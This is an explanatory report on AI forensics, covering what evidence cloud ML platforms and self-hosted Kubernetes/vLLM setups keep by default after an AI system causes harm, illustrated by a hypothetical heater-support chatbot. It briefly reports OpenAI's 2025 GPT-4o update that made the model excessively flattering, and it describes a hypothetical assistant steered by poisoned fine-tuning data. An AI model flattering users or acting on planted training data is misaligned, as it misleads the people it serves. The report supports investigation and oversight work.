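# Default settings in machine-learning platforms and the evidence they leave after an AI failure

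## What an investigator needs to know after a model fails

A machine-learning platform is the software, often rented from a cloud company, on which an organisation trains, stores or runs AI models. Every platform comes with defaults. A default is what a product does if the customer changes no setting, and some defaults concern record-keeping: whether the platform saves the text of a conversation, how long it keeps that text, who can read or delete it. These settings draw little attention in ordinary use. They matter once an AI system has injured someone or destroyed something, and an investigator has to work out what happened from whatever records exist. Researchers call this work AI forensics. (The same phrase sometimes means detectives using AI on ordinary cases, which is a different subject.)

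### The parts of a deployed system

The system a user calls "the AI" has several parts, and any of them can be faulty. The central part is the model, which consists of weights, often billions of numbers produced by training. A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is. Software then selects one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling settings control the selection, and the best known is temperature, which sets how strongly the selection favours the most probable fragments. Because the selection is partly random, the same question can get two different answers.

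The weights change only when somebody trains the model further, but the text that goes into the model changes with every request. A developer usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents and inserts the passages that best match the user's question. The context window is everything the model receives for one reply, from the system prompt to the latest message. Serving software loads the weights, accepts requests and sends back replies. The model may also be able to call tools, which are programs that do things like look up an order, send an email or run code. An agent is a system that pursues a task through repeated tool calls, and its scaffolding is the code that connects the model to prompts and tools.

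*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a support agent that usually gives accurate advice because it looks up each customer's order history. Sometimes the order system's request limit blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. An engineer who examined only the model's weights would not find the cause of this failure.

### Six questions about a 45-day-old complaint

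In a hypothetical case, a company that sells gas heaters runs a support assistant on its website. It rents the model from a provider but wrote the system prompt itself, and it connected the assistant to its product manuals and to a tool that opens repair tickets. On 1 March, a customer writes that her heater keeps shutting off, and the assistant tells her to tape over the air vent. She does, and is hospitalized with carbon monoxide poisoning. The company receives her complaint on 15 April, 45 days later. By then, it has revised its manuals twice and the provider has released a new version of the model.

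To establish what went into the model, the company needs the whole context window from 1 March: the customer's words, the system prompt and any passages the search pulled from the manuals. The usual source is an invocation log, which records a call to a model, with or without the text of the request and response. A log without the text can prove that a call took place at 14:02, but not what was said about vents. The company can't recover the passages by repeating the search, because the manuals have since changed.

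An investigator needs to know what the system said or did. For a chatbot this is the reply, and for an agent it includes every action. The best record of an agent's run is a transcript, which contains all the messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results in order. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) compared disk images taken before and after each action of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and found that its session transcripts were the richest single source of evidence. A trace, which is a linked set of timed records of the steps taken to handle one request, serves a similar purpose. These records need to be detailed because an incident can start at different steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists possible causes that include a tool malfunctioning and the agent picking the wrong tool, passing it the wrong arguments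 or calling several tools in a bad order. If the assistant promised the customer a repair visit, the ticket system should have its own record of whether a ticket was opened.

An investigator needs to know exactly which system produced the output, including the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, document store and serving software. A common obstacle is the mutable name, a label such as "latest" or "main" that can be reassigned to a different model. If the company's code requested "latest" on 1 March and the log recorded only that word, the label may point to a different model by 15 April. A model registry, which lists stored model versions and records which one is in use, helps if someone kept it up to date.

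An investigator also needs to know how that version was made. This is recorded in its lineage, the links from a deployed model back to its data, code, settings and parent models. The heater company rents its model, so the provider holds most of the lineage. The exception would be any fine-tuning, which is extra training on the company's own examples. If the company had fine-tuned the model on old support chats, it would want to know whether an employee in those chats had given the same advice about vents.

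*Who changed what, and when?* An audit log records who did what to a system and when, not what the model said. The company could use it to learn who edited the system prompt in February, or who switched off a safety filter or the invocation log. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep change logs for each model version, covering the training data and the scaffolding.

An investigator needs to know whether the record can be trusted, because the company has an interest in the outcome and its staff can probably edit its files. Investigators therefore keep a chain of custody, a documented history of who has held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute a hash of each file on collection (a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters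 the file), store the file where nobody can overwrite it, and log every transfer. This works well for weights and datasets but less well for a document store that people edit every week, because even a perfectly preserved copy of the manuals from 15 April shows only what they said on that date.

A provider may also update or retire a rented model between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the field lacks what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving context that produced it. Without this link, an outsider who tests the model a month after the incident has to assume that it hasn't changed.

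### What happened, and why

Complete records would show the company what happened on 1 March, but they might not show why the model recommended tape. If the log showed that the search had inserted a passage about sealing the vent of a different appliance, that would largely explain the recommendation. If the context contained no such passage, the cause would lie in how the model's weights respond to that context, and finding it usually takes experiments on the model.

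The simplest experiment is replay, which means running the same system on the same input to see whether the behaviour recurs. An exact repeat is hard to get even with the original settings. Another experiment is resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing it, to test what caused an action. Both are possible only if the March version still exists and someone has permission to run it. Both also need many runs. Gruber and Hilgert warn that identical inputs need not produce identical traces, so one replay in which the assistant gives safe advice does not rule out a fault. A tendency to recommend tape once in 200 conversations would not show up in most single tests.

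A model's written reasoning can help an investigator find the cause of a failure. Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain it, but they also note that it does not always match the computation behind the answer. Even full access can leave the cause uncertain. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. The company had the weights, the training data and the logs, but its published explanation was still a hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem together.

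Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, draw a similar distinction for criminal investigations. They paired questions that detectives might ask with the evidence available for each, and judged whether existing forensic methods were adequate. They concluded that established methods can show which actions an AI system performed, but that the field needs new techniques to link those actions to a user's input. Blame for a harmful act may depend on that link.

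### Who can reach the evidence, and how long it lasts

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by how much access the investigator has. White-box access means having the weights, the training data and the process that produced the weights. In the heater case, only the provider has this. The heater company has grey-box access, which covers logs, prompts, the document store, tool records and configuration, but not the model's internals. A regulator or the customer's lawyer starts with black-box access, which covers inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside. Anything more depends on cooperation, and often the only inside view is a postmortem, an organisation's published account of what failed and why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real cases don't always fit these categories neatly. For example, an investigator may have a model's weights but none of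 its training data.

A hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product illustrates the difference. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant can show that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can demonstrate a pattern of harm by studying a substitute model, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its input. These confidence levels are illustrative and have not been measured.

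Some evidence also disappears sooner than the rest, so conventional digital investigators follow an order of volatility, collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose such an order for AI systems. The table lists its nine layers alongside the heater case.

| Layer, most volatile first | What it holds | The heater case on 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Intermediate results on the chips that run the model | Gone, probably within seconds |
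| Context window | The full text the model received | Gone unless something logged it |
| Network and tool traffic | Requests, replies and tool calls in transit | Gone unless a capture was running |
| Host memory | Working state of the serving and agent software | Almost certainly overwritten |
| Serving and inference logs | Requests, responses, routing decisions | Depends on the logging and retention settings |
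| Document store | The manuals and their search index | Present, but revised twice |
| Agent traces and memory | Tool calls and accumulated notes | Present if the software saved them |
| Weights and checkpoints | The trained model | With the provider, if it keeps old versions |
| Training data and lineage | How the model came about | With the provider |

The logs listed in the table are the heater company's best hope, but whether they still exist depends on the retention period, which is how long a system keeps a record before deleting it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under a 30-day rule, the provider would have deleted its copy of the conversation on 31 March, 15 days before the complaint.

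Evidence lower in the table lasts longer and often explains more, but the injured party is less likely to be able to get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion between volatility and reachability. Their ranking is a proposal, and settings can change the order. An agent trace kept for 14 days will be gone long before a manual that the company revises once a year, and a log copied to cheap storage may last longer than the model itself.

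In FALC, short for Forensic AI Life Cycle, Staeves and colleagues widen the search by listing the evidence that each of seven stages can leave behind: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. They give the stages no order because they fear an investigator would otherwise skip the stages after the one in which the trouble began. Much of the evidence is mundane, such as billing records, which may be all that remains when the investigator can't access the model. Version histories and backups can show the state of a system on a given date, so the heater company might recover the exact system prompt of 1 March from its code repository even without an invocation log.

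They therefore advise investigators to start with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and to analyse the model itself only as a last resort, because reliable methods for doing so do not exist yet. They tried the catalogue on the public file of a US investigation into the crash of an automated Uber test car. Of the 30 pieces of AI-related evidence they found, 26 belonged to governance and quality assurance, and most of those were policies and procedures. This is a single case that they chose themselves, so it is weak support for a general rule. Such records are also much more useful for establishing who changed a system than for recovering a lost conversation.

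### Why defaults matter

On 1 March nobody at the heater company had any reason to save that particular conversation, so the text was lost unless the system was already saving conversations. Many platforms save them only if a customer has turned the feature on. On Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models, logging is disabled by default, according to AWS's *Model invocation logging*.

The most careful evidence on how many customers change default settings comes from older server software. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) examined the configurations of all the many thousands of customers running one version of a commercial storage system. Only 25 of the system's 412 settings had been changed by more than half of the customers, and 223 had been changed by fewer than 1%. Smaller samples from the Apache web server and the MySQL database showed the same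 pattern.

Leaving a setting alone is often the right choice, so these figures alone do not show neglect. The study's error data are stronger evidence. Of 207 configuration errors in the storage system, 94 arose because a customer had wrongly kept a default. Users of Hadoop, a data-processing system, suffered two major data losses because the default storage location was a temporary directory that did not survive a restart. Xu and colleagues also found that people mostly change settings whose effects they can see. Logging has almost no visible effect until someone needs the log, so people are likely to neglect its settings, though the study did not test this.

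Other evidence is weaker. UIE's *Do users change their settings* (2011) describes an informal survey of several hundred Microsoft Word users, of whom fewer than 5% had changed any settings, even though automatic saving was off by default. On AI platforms, Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 91% of organisations using Amazon SageMaker, a service for building models, had at least one notebook (an interactive coding workspace) with the risky default of full administrator access. Tenable sells cloud security, and its figure includes a company with 200 notebooks even if only one has that default. None of the three measured how often customers leave logging off.

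A case from outside AI shows how missing logs can limit an investigation. In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals through Microsoft's cloud. The US State Department noticed because it had paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Customers without that licence could not see the log. The intrusion may have begun before the published date of 15 May, but the start is uncertain because the standard retention period for logs was 30 days. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the intruders had obtained its signing key but lacked the logs to determine the answer.

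In March 2024, the Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logging by default and at no extra charge. Microsoft had already announced that it would give standard-tier customers access to more types of logs and keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of 90.

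## Hosted models on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds

The Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendation concerned audit logs, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft now do fairly well on these. By default, each keeps a free record of changes to a customer's cloud resources. But none of them records the text of calls to an AI model in the customer's logs unless the customer asks for it. The heater company could therefore find out who set up its assistant, but probably not what the assistant wrote about the vent.

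The main services for renting models on these clouds are Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI (now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service (now part of Microsoft Foundry). The defaults below are from late 2026 and can change within months. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, previously stated in its documentation that customers could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to share data with the model's provider. It now states that they agree to possible review by AWS instead. An investigator therefore needs the documentation from the day of the incident.

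### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock's invocation log is off by default. A customer has to switch it on separately for each account in each Region (Amazon's term for a geographic group of data centres). If a company switches logging on in Virginia and later moves some traffic to Oregon, the Oregon traffic is not logged unless the company switches logging on there too. The customer also has to choose whether to send the records to CloudWatch Logs (a searchable log service) or S3 (Amazon's general file storage).

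According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, each record includes the time, a request ID, the model's identifier, the identity that made the call, the number of input and output tokens (text fragments), and the bodies of the request and the response. The request body matters most to an investigator because it should contain the system prompt, any manual passages the application inserted and any sampling settings it sent. The model identifier can be specific enough to include a date (20250514 in AWS's sample record), but the field may instead hold the name of an inference profile, which is a routing arrangement.

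Bedrock fills in every field except an optional set of tags that the application can attach to each call. If the heater company's developers had put a conversation number in those tags, an investigator could pull up the customer's chat directly. Otherwise she would have to search for words like "vent" or match times.

Bedrock's invocation log can be incomplete even when logging is on. Bedrock stores any request or response larger than 100 KB as a separate file in S3, so a customer who chose only CloudWatch would not have the text of the longest calls. In English, 100 KB is roughly 25,000 tokens, which is a lot for a support chat but not for an agent reading through files. The customer also selects which kinds of data to log (text, images, embeddings or video). The log covers only calls sent to a web address called bedrock-runtime, so it omits calls sent to another address, bedrock-mantle.

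AWS leaves model invocation logging off by default in Amazon Bedrock, but AWS staff recommend turning it on. Bhatnagar's *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation* calls it a best practice and supplies a template that can switch it on across many accounts and Regions. The template also sets up a second S3 store, which records who reads, uploads or deletes files in the first. Security scanners such as Prowler can check automatically whether invocation logging is on.

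### What CloudTrail shows when invocation logging is off

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, runs from the day a customer opens an account. It records management events by default, but records data events only on request and for an extra charge. How much evidence a Bedrock call leaves depends largely on which of these categories AWS has put the call in.

Ordinary model calls through bedrock-runtime count as management events, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. A CloudTrail entry shows who made the call, when, from which internet address and to which model, but not the text of the request or reply. When the model streams its reply, a further entry gives the token counts. In AWS's example, the request was 18,694 tokens and the reply was 356. The console shows the last 90 days of management events without any setup, but a customer who wants a longer record must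 create what AWS calls a trail.

On 15 April, the heater company could still find the calls its assistant made at 14:02 on 1 March. But every CloudTrail entry lists the company's own server as the caller, so if 40 customers were chatting at that minute, the log would not show which call belonged to the woman with the faulty heater. If she had kept a screenshot and the reply was streamed, the company could look for a call with about as many output tokens as the reply in the screenshot.

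AWS treats several other operations as data events, including calls to Bedrock's agents, searches of its document stores and checks by its safety filters, called guardrails. By default, CloudTrail does not record the search that fetched a passage from the manual, or whether a filter intervened. Even when filter checks are recorded, if several guardrails examine the same call, the entry does not identify which guardrail produced which result.

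On bedrock-mantle, even the model call is a data event. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* states that customers who want an audit trail of these calls must enable it explicitly. By default, neither the text nor a CloudTrail entry for the call is kept, although CloudTrail does record the creation of fine-tuning jobs. Two companies using the same model on Bedrock could have very different evidence because their developers put different web addresses in their code.

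### Google, Microsoft and SageMaker

On Google's platform, a customer turns on request and response logging separately for each foundation model, and the records go to a table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Logging works for Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude, but Claude customers must use a regional address because the global one does not support it. The table has columns for the full request, the full response and the model version, which an investigator would check. For Gemini models, the version column often contains only the word "default", and the version that name refers to can change. The platform does not log request-response pairs larger than 10 MB.

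Google's Admin Activity audit logs record changes such as deploying a model or starting a tuning job, and customers cannot turn them off. Its Data Access audit logs cover the use of models and are off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. So by default, a Vertex AI customer has no audit record that a particular call took place, whereas a Bedrock customer using bedrock-runtime does.

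Google also logs changes to a document store in different streams. Creating or deleting a collection of documents is an Admin Activity event, but uploading, importing or deleting a file in the collection is a Data Access event. If the heater company kept its manuals there, the default audit log would show who created the collection but not who replaced a manual in March.

Google Cloud keeps Admin Activity logs for 400 days, and the customer can't change that period. It keeps Data Access logs for 30 days unless the customer sets another period, so a company that had enabled them but kept the default would still have lost the entries for 1 March by the time of the complaint.

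Microsoft's cloud automatically collects metrics, which are counts and timings rather than records of individual calls. It breaks them down by model name and version and keeps them for 93 days. If only one version handled requests on the afternoon of 1 March, an investigator could identify it from the metrics, which makes them more useful than Google's "default". Azure does not collect or store records of individual calls until the customer creates a diagnostic setting and chooses a destination, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*.

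Azure's RequestResponse log category leaves out the inputs and outputs, according to *Microsoft Foundry Integration* by Elastic, a company that sells log-analysis software. To capture the text with Azure's own tools, the customer has to place a separate product, API Management, between the application and the model. Someone who saw that RequestResponse logging was on could easily assume that it had saved the conversation.

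Azure records changes to resources in an activity log without any configuration. Customers cannot edit or delete the log's entries, and Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* gives a retention period of 90 days. Azure stores the identity of the person who created a resource only in this log, so that information is lost after 90 days unless the customer has exported it.

Amazon SageMaker, unlike Bedrock, lets customers deploy their own models behind a web address called an endpoint. Its equivalent of an invocation log is data capture, which saves nothing unless the customer turns it on in the endpoint's configuration. The customer chooses what percentage of requests to capture, and whether to save inputs, outputs or both. SageMaker may stop capturing when the endpoint's disk fills up, so heavy traffic can leave a gap in the record. CloudTrail does not record calls to these endpoints by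 default.

| Service | Text of requests and responses | Record of each call | Record of configuration changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock through bedrock-runtime | Off | On, 90 days | On, 90 days |
| Bedrock through bedrock-mantle | Outside the invocation log | Off | On, 90 days |
| SageMaker endpoint | Off | Off | On, 90 days |
| Google Vertex AI | Off | Off; 30 days once enabled | On, 400 days |
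| Azure OpenAI | Off; needs a separate gateway | Off; totals only | On, 90 days |

### Logging a sample of requests

Google and SageMaker both let customers log a fraction of their traffic. Google's documentation presents this as a way to reduce storage costs and gives 10% as an example. A 10% sample is enough to measure average quality, but it would probably omit the request involved in a particular injury.

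If the platform records a random 10% of requests, it has a 10% chance of capturing any particular harmful reply. If a fault occurs *n* times, the chance of capturing at least one instance is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90% at 22 instances and 99% at 44. At a sampling rate of 1%, a 90% chance requires 230 instances.

Suppose the heater assistant recommends tape once in every 200 conversations. After about 4,400 conversations, it would have given that advice to 22 people, and the log would still probably not include the reply that injured this customer.

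The chance of capturing the reply about tape is a little higher if she kept talking, because many chat applications resend the whole conversation with every new message. The reply would then appear in the input of each later call, so three more messages would give four chances to capture it and raise the overall probability to about 34%. A company could capture far more of the relevant conversations by sampling most traffic lightly and keeping every conversation that leads to a complaint or a repair ticket. It would have to set this up before the incident and hold the text until it knows which conversations to keep.

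### The provider's own copy

When the customer has no log, the provider may still have the text. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for most uses of its API. These logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. It uses them to enforce its policies, and a customer cannot simply look up a conversation in them.

OpenAI also stores "application state", the data a feature needs to work. The Responses API, one way of calling a model, stores responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. The older Chat Completions interface generally stores none, while objects in the Conversations interface remain until someone deletes them. Developers would normally choose between these for programming reasons. If the heater company had called OpenAI directly and built its assistant on Conversations, it could probably still have read the 1 March exchange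 in April, but it could not have done so with either of the other interfaces.

Anthropic's default is less clear. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that it was 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now states that conversation content is not retained by default, except for a group of the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which require 30-day retention. But it also labels 30-day retention "standard" in its instructions for changing the setting, and Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* refers to organisations that already retain data for 30 days. Customers would have to check the setting on their own accounts.

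Some customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses once it has answered. OpenAI grants these only on approval, and it then ignores any request from the customer's software to store a response. Even under these contracts, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. A zero-retention customer that has left its own logging off has no copy of ordinary conversations except in its own application.

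Using a model through a cloud company changes who holds any copy of the prompts and replies. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock keeps them for up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and AWS staff may review them, but it retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8. Microsoft first uses automated checks that do not store the text. If these detect signs of abuse, Azure may store a sample of prompts and replies for human review. Customers approved by Microsoft can have this storage turned off, and an investigator can confirm that it is off by checking that the ContentLogging property in the resource's description is "false".

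None of this would help the heater company much. A 30-day copy would be deleted by 15 April, and the longer periods apply to content that looks like misuse. A customer asking why her heater keeps shutting off does not look like misuse, even if the answer she gets is dangerous.

### When a court stops deletion

A lawsuit can also change retention periods. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers argued that conversations deleted by ChatGPT users might contain evidence of the model reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

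The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and most API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts, who had no stored data to preserve. OpenAI objected that the demand was far too broad and forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had no part in the case. One ChatGPT user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that the order could set a precedent for other lawsuits. Wang denied the user's request, and in June District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection.

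On 9 October 2025 Wang approved the parties' joint request to end, as of 26 September, OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged.

The case shows investigators that data may be kept beyond a published retention period. OpenAI's current documentation makes an exception to its 30-day limit where the law requires longer retention. But an order like Wang's can only preserve records that still exist. If the heater company's customer had gone to court on 15 April, a court order could not have recovered a conversation deleted on 31 March.

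### The case for logging less

The privacy objection applies to ordinary company logs as well as to court orders. People tell a support assistant about their health, their children and when they will be away from home. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as its purpose requires, but it sets no fixed number of days. "In case it's useful" is a weak purpose, but a company can justify keeping a log to investigate injuries if it states that purpose and sets a date for deletion.

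Stored conversation logs can also be stolen. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. A company that never stores conversations cannot leak them this way. This gives some customers, such as hospitals, a reason to want zero retention, though they must then rely on other records if the system harms a patient.

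Cost is the weakest of the usual objections to keeping logs. One million requests a day at 8 KB each come to 8 GB a day, or about 2.9 TB a year. Amazon's long-standing list price for standard S3 storage in Virginia is 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month. At that rate, storing a year of logs costs about $67 a month, or roughly $800 a year. CloudWatch is more expensive. Its usual list price is 50 cents per gigabyte received, so sending it the same logs would cost about $1,460 a year before storage.

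Calling the model costs far more than storing the log. Eight kilobytes is about 2,000 tokens, so even at an assumed $1 per million tokens the company would pay about $730,000 a year for the calls. S3 storage would add about 0.1%. Logging only a 10% sample would save around $725 a year and lose the records of nine in ten conversations.

Longer requests cost more to store. The call in AWS's CloudTrail example used about 19,000 tokens, or about 76 KB of text. A million such calls a day would produce about 28 TB of logs in a year, which would cost about $640 a month to keep in S3, although the bill for the model would rise too. These figures leave out the staff time needed to secure the logs, answer people who ask for their data and delete it on schedule. For a small company, that time may well cost more than the storage.

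Keeping logs for a short, fixed period and tightly restricting access can meet most of the privacy objection. A 90-day limit would have kept the 1 March conversation until 30 May, long enough for this complaint. It would not help if nobody connected an injury to the assistant until the following year, and no retention period suits both an investigator and a user who doesn't want the chat kept.

### The 45-day complaint under each cloud's defaults

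The default logs on all three clouds would not include the model's input or output from 1 March. The heater company would have a record of the chat only if its own application had saved it, or if its developers had happened to use a feature that stores conversations.

The records only partly identify the system that produced the reply, and how much they show depends on the cloud. Bedrock would identify the model for calls through bedrock-runtime, and Azure's metrics would show which versions were in use that day. Google's defaults would provide neither, so the company would have to rely on the model name in its own code. None of these records includes the system prompt or the state of the manuals.

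The provider still holds most of the model's lineage. If the company had fine-tuned the model, the default audit logs could show that a tuning job ran and sometimes which training file it used, but not what the file contained. AWS and Azure keep these records for 90 days, so by 15 April they would no longer show a job from the previous November, while Google would still have the record.

These defaults are most useful for finding out who changed what. All three clouds would still show February's changes to deployments and other resources, including, on AWS, anyone switching off invocation logging. None of the three clouds would show an edit to a system prompt that the company kept in its own code.

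An investigator can put reasonable trust in these audit records because customers cannot alter them. But invocation logs sit in the customer's own storage, where an administrator with the right permissions can delete them. The extra access log in Bhatnagar's template exists only if someone installed it. Google offers tamper-proof logging of conversations for some advanced Claude models, but that copy goes to Anthropic's safety staff.

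## An open-weight model served on Kubernetes

So far the heater company has rented its model from a provider that holds the weights. The company could instead use an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and run it on its own machines. It could then keep the March version and rerun it for as long as it liked. But nobody outside the company would keep a 30-day copy of the conversations or an audit log, so the only records would be the ones the company's own software made.

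A common setup uses the Hugging Face Hub, vLLM and Kubernetes. The Hub is a website where developers publish models in repositories, which are folders with a full history of changes. vLLM is open-source software for serving models. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. It runs each program in a container, which holds the program and everything it needs. Kubernetes creates containers from stored files called images. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes starts and stops together, and a node is a machine that pods run on.

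Kubernetes treats pods as disposable and replaces them when a machine fails, demand changes or someone installs an update. This keeps a service running, but much of what a pod has stored, including possible evidence of a failure, disappears with it.

### Which model the server loaded

Hugging Face's download library fetches the latest version from the repository's main branch unless the developer specifies another, according to the company's *Hub Python Library documentation*. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* gives the same default for version 1.2.2 of the library. vLLM has its own revision setting, which is empty by default in the copy of its documentation hosted by Mintlify, so vLLM also loads the latest version on the main branch.

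"Main" refers to a new version of the files every time the publisher changes one. A developer can instead request a version by its commit hash, which always refers to the same files. The hash is a 40-character code that the Hub's version-control system computes from the files and their history.

Besides the weights, a repository usually contains a chat template, which arranges the system prompt and messages into one text for the model. It often also contains recommended sampling settings, which vLLM applies unless the operator overrides them. The publisher can therefore change how a model replies without changing its weights.

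Container images have the same weakness. Many companies run the image with the tag "latest", and by default Kubernetes checks for a newer image each time it starts a container with that tag. A company can instead specify the image by its digest, a hash of the contents that always identifies the same image.

Suppose the heater company's configuration names a repository without a revision and a vLLM image with the tag "latest". On 10 March the model's publisher edits the chat template. On 24 March the vLLM project releases a new version. The company's pods download both changes on 2 April, when routine maintenance restarts them. On 15 April an engineer compares the configuration file with the copy from 1 March and finds no difference. She could easily believe she is testing the system that recommended tape, even though the template and the serving software have both changed.

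| Name in the configuration | In use on 1 March | In use on 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository, no revision | Commit 3f9c… | Commit b21e… |
| vLLM image, "latest" | Digest 77ab… | Digest 0d54… |

If maintenance had restarted only one of three pods, the company would have been running two versions at once, and the answer a customer got would have depended on which pod handled the request.

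If the configuration file had specified a commit hash and an image digest, the restart would have loaded the same model files and the same version of vLLM as before. A deliberate upgrade would then appear as an edit to that file. The drawback is that somebody has to update the hashes to get security fixes.

A company that didn't pin the model version may still be able to recover it. Hugging Face's library saves each download in a folder whose path includes the commit hash. If that folder is on a permanent disk, the engineer may find the March version next to the April one, with dates. If it was in the container's temporary storage, Kubernetes deleted it along with the pod. The repository's history on the Hub shows when the publisher changed the files, but she would also need to know when each pod last downloaded them.

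A hash identifies exactly which version of the model the company ran, but if the publisher deletes the repository, the company can't run that version again unless it kept its own copy of the files. A copy would also make the company less dependent on the security of Hugging Face, which was attacked in July 2026. Only the publisher's training records can show how the model was trained.

### What vLLM writes to its log

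vLLM used to log requests by default. In the documentation for version 0.10.0, vLLM listed an option to disable request logging, and it was off. By version 0.11.2 vLLM had reversed this, so that the server logs requests only if the operator enables it. In the forum thread *No Received request after vllm v0.10.2*, a user noticed that the familiar log lines had stopped appearing and learned that the default had changed.

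The new default is better for privacy because the older one put customers' words into ordinary server logs, where any engineer with log access could read them. But a company that relied on the old behaviour could lose its only record of conversations by upgrading, even if it changed no settings. If it used the "latest" image tag, a restart would be enough to trigger the upgrade.

Turning request logging back on does not by itself record the text of prompts or replies. In version 0.19.0, according to vLLM, the normal log level (INFO) records the request's ID, its parameters and any LoRA adapter in use (a small add-on that modifies the model's weights). The prompt is logged only at DEBUG, the most detailed level. Logging the model's replies requires a separate option, which Red Hat, the seller of a supported version of vLLM, also lists as off by default. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* shows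 request logging off in release 3.4 too.

These settings are easy to get wrong. In *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, a user had enabled both options and set the level to DEBUG, but the log contained replies and no prompts. The user had set a variable called VLLM_LOG_LEVEL, while vLLM's documentation calls it VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL, which may fully explain the missing prompts. The user found the gap by checking the log, but someone who had not checked would have discovered it during an investigation.

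By default, vLLM still logs periodic statistics about its workload, and its web server normally logs the time and status code of each request. A request log could confirm that the assistant answered something at 14:02 on 1 March. Whether that log exists depends on the product, because Red Hat's *Chapter 5. vLLM arguments reference* describes a Kubernetes deployment that disables it by default.

### How long container logs last

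Kubernetes captures whatever a container prints and stores it on the node. The defaults below come from the documentation for versions 1.35 and 1.36. Version 1.37 followed on 26 August 2026, according to Kubernetes (2026).

By default, Kubernetes starts a new log file when the current one reaches 10 MiB and keeps up to five files per container, or about 50 MiB in total, according to Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*. If the heater company had enabled full text logging and each request with its reply took 8 KB, 50 MiB would hold about 6,500 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, the conversation of 1 March would be deleted in under a week. Some organisations package Kubernetes with different limits. For example, Gardener, which manages clusters, starts a new file at 100 MB.

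The limit is on size, not age, so a service that logs little may keep its logs for months and a busy one for an hour. An investigator can also miss logs that still exist, because kubectl logs, the usual command for reading them, returns only the newest file. If a pod has written 40 MiB, the command shows at most 10 MiB, and the investigator has to read the rest from the node's disk.

Container logs often last only as long as the container. When a container crashes and restarts, Kubernetes by default keeps the logs of one terminated container, so a second crash can remove the record of the first. Logs are also lost when a node runs short of resources and evicts a pod, or when someone deletes a pod. According to groundcover, a company that sells monitoring software, Kubernetes deletes a container's logs when it removes the container, unless another tool has already copied them elsewhere.

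A quick fix can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Kubernetes normally installs an update by starting new pods and deleting the old ones. If the customer had complained on 2 March and the engineers had corrected the assistant within the hour, the update would have destroyed the logs of the conversation they needed to study. To keep those logs, they would have had to copy them off the nodes before deploying anything.

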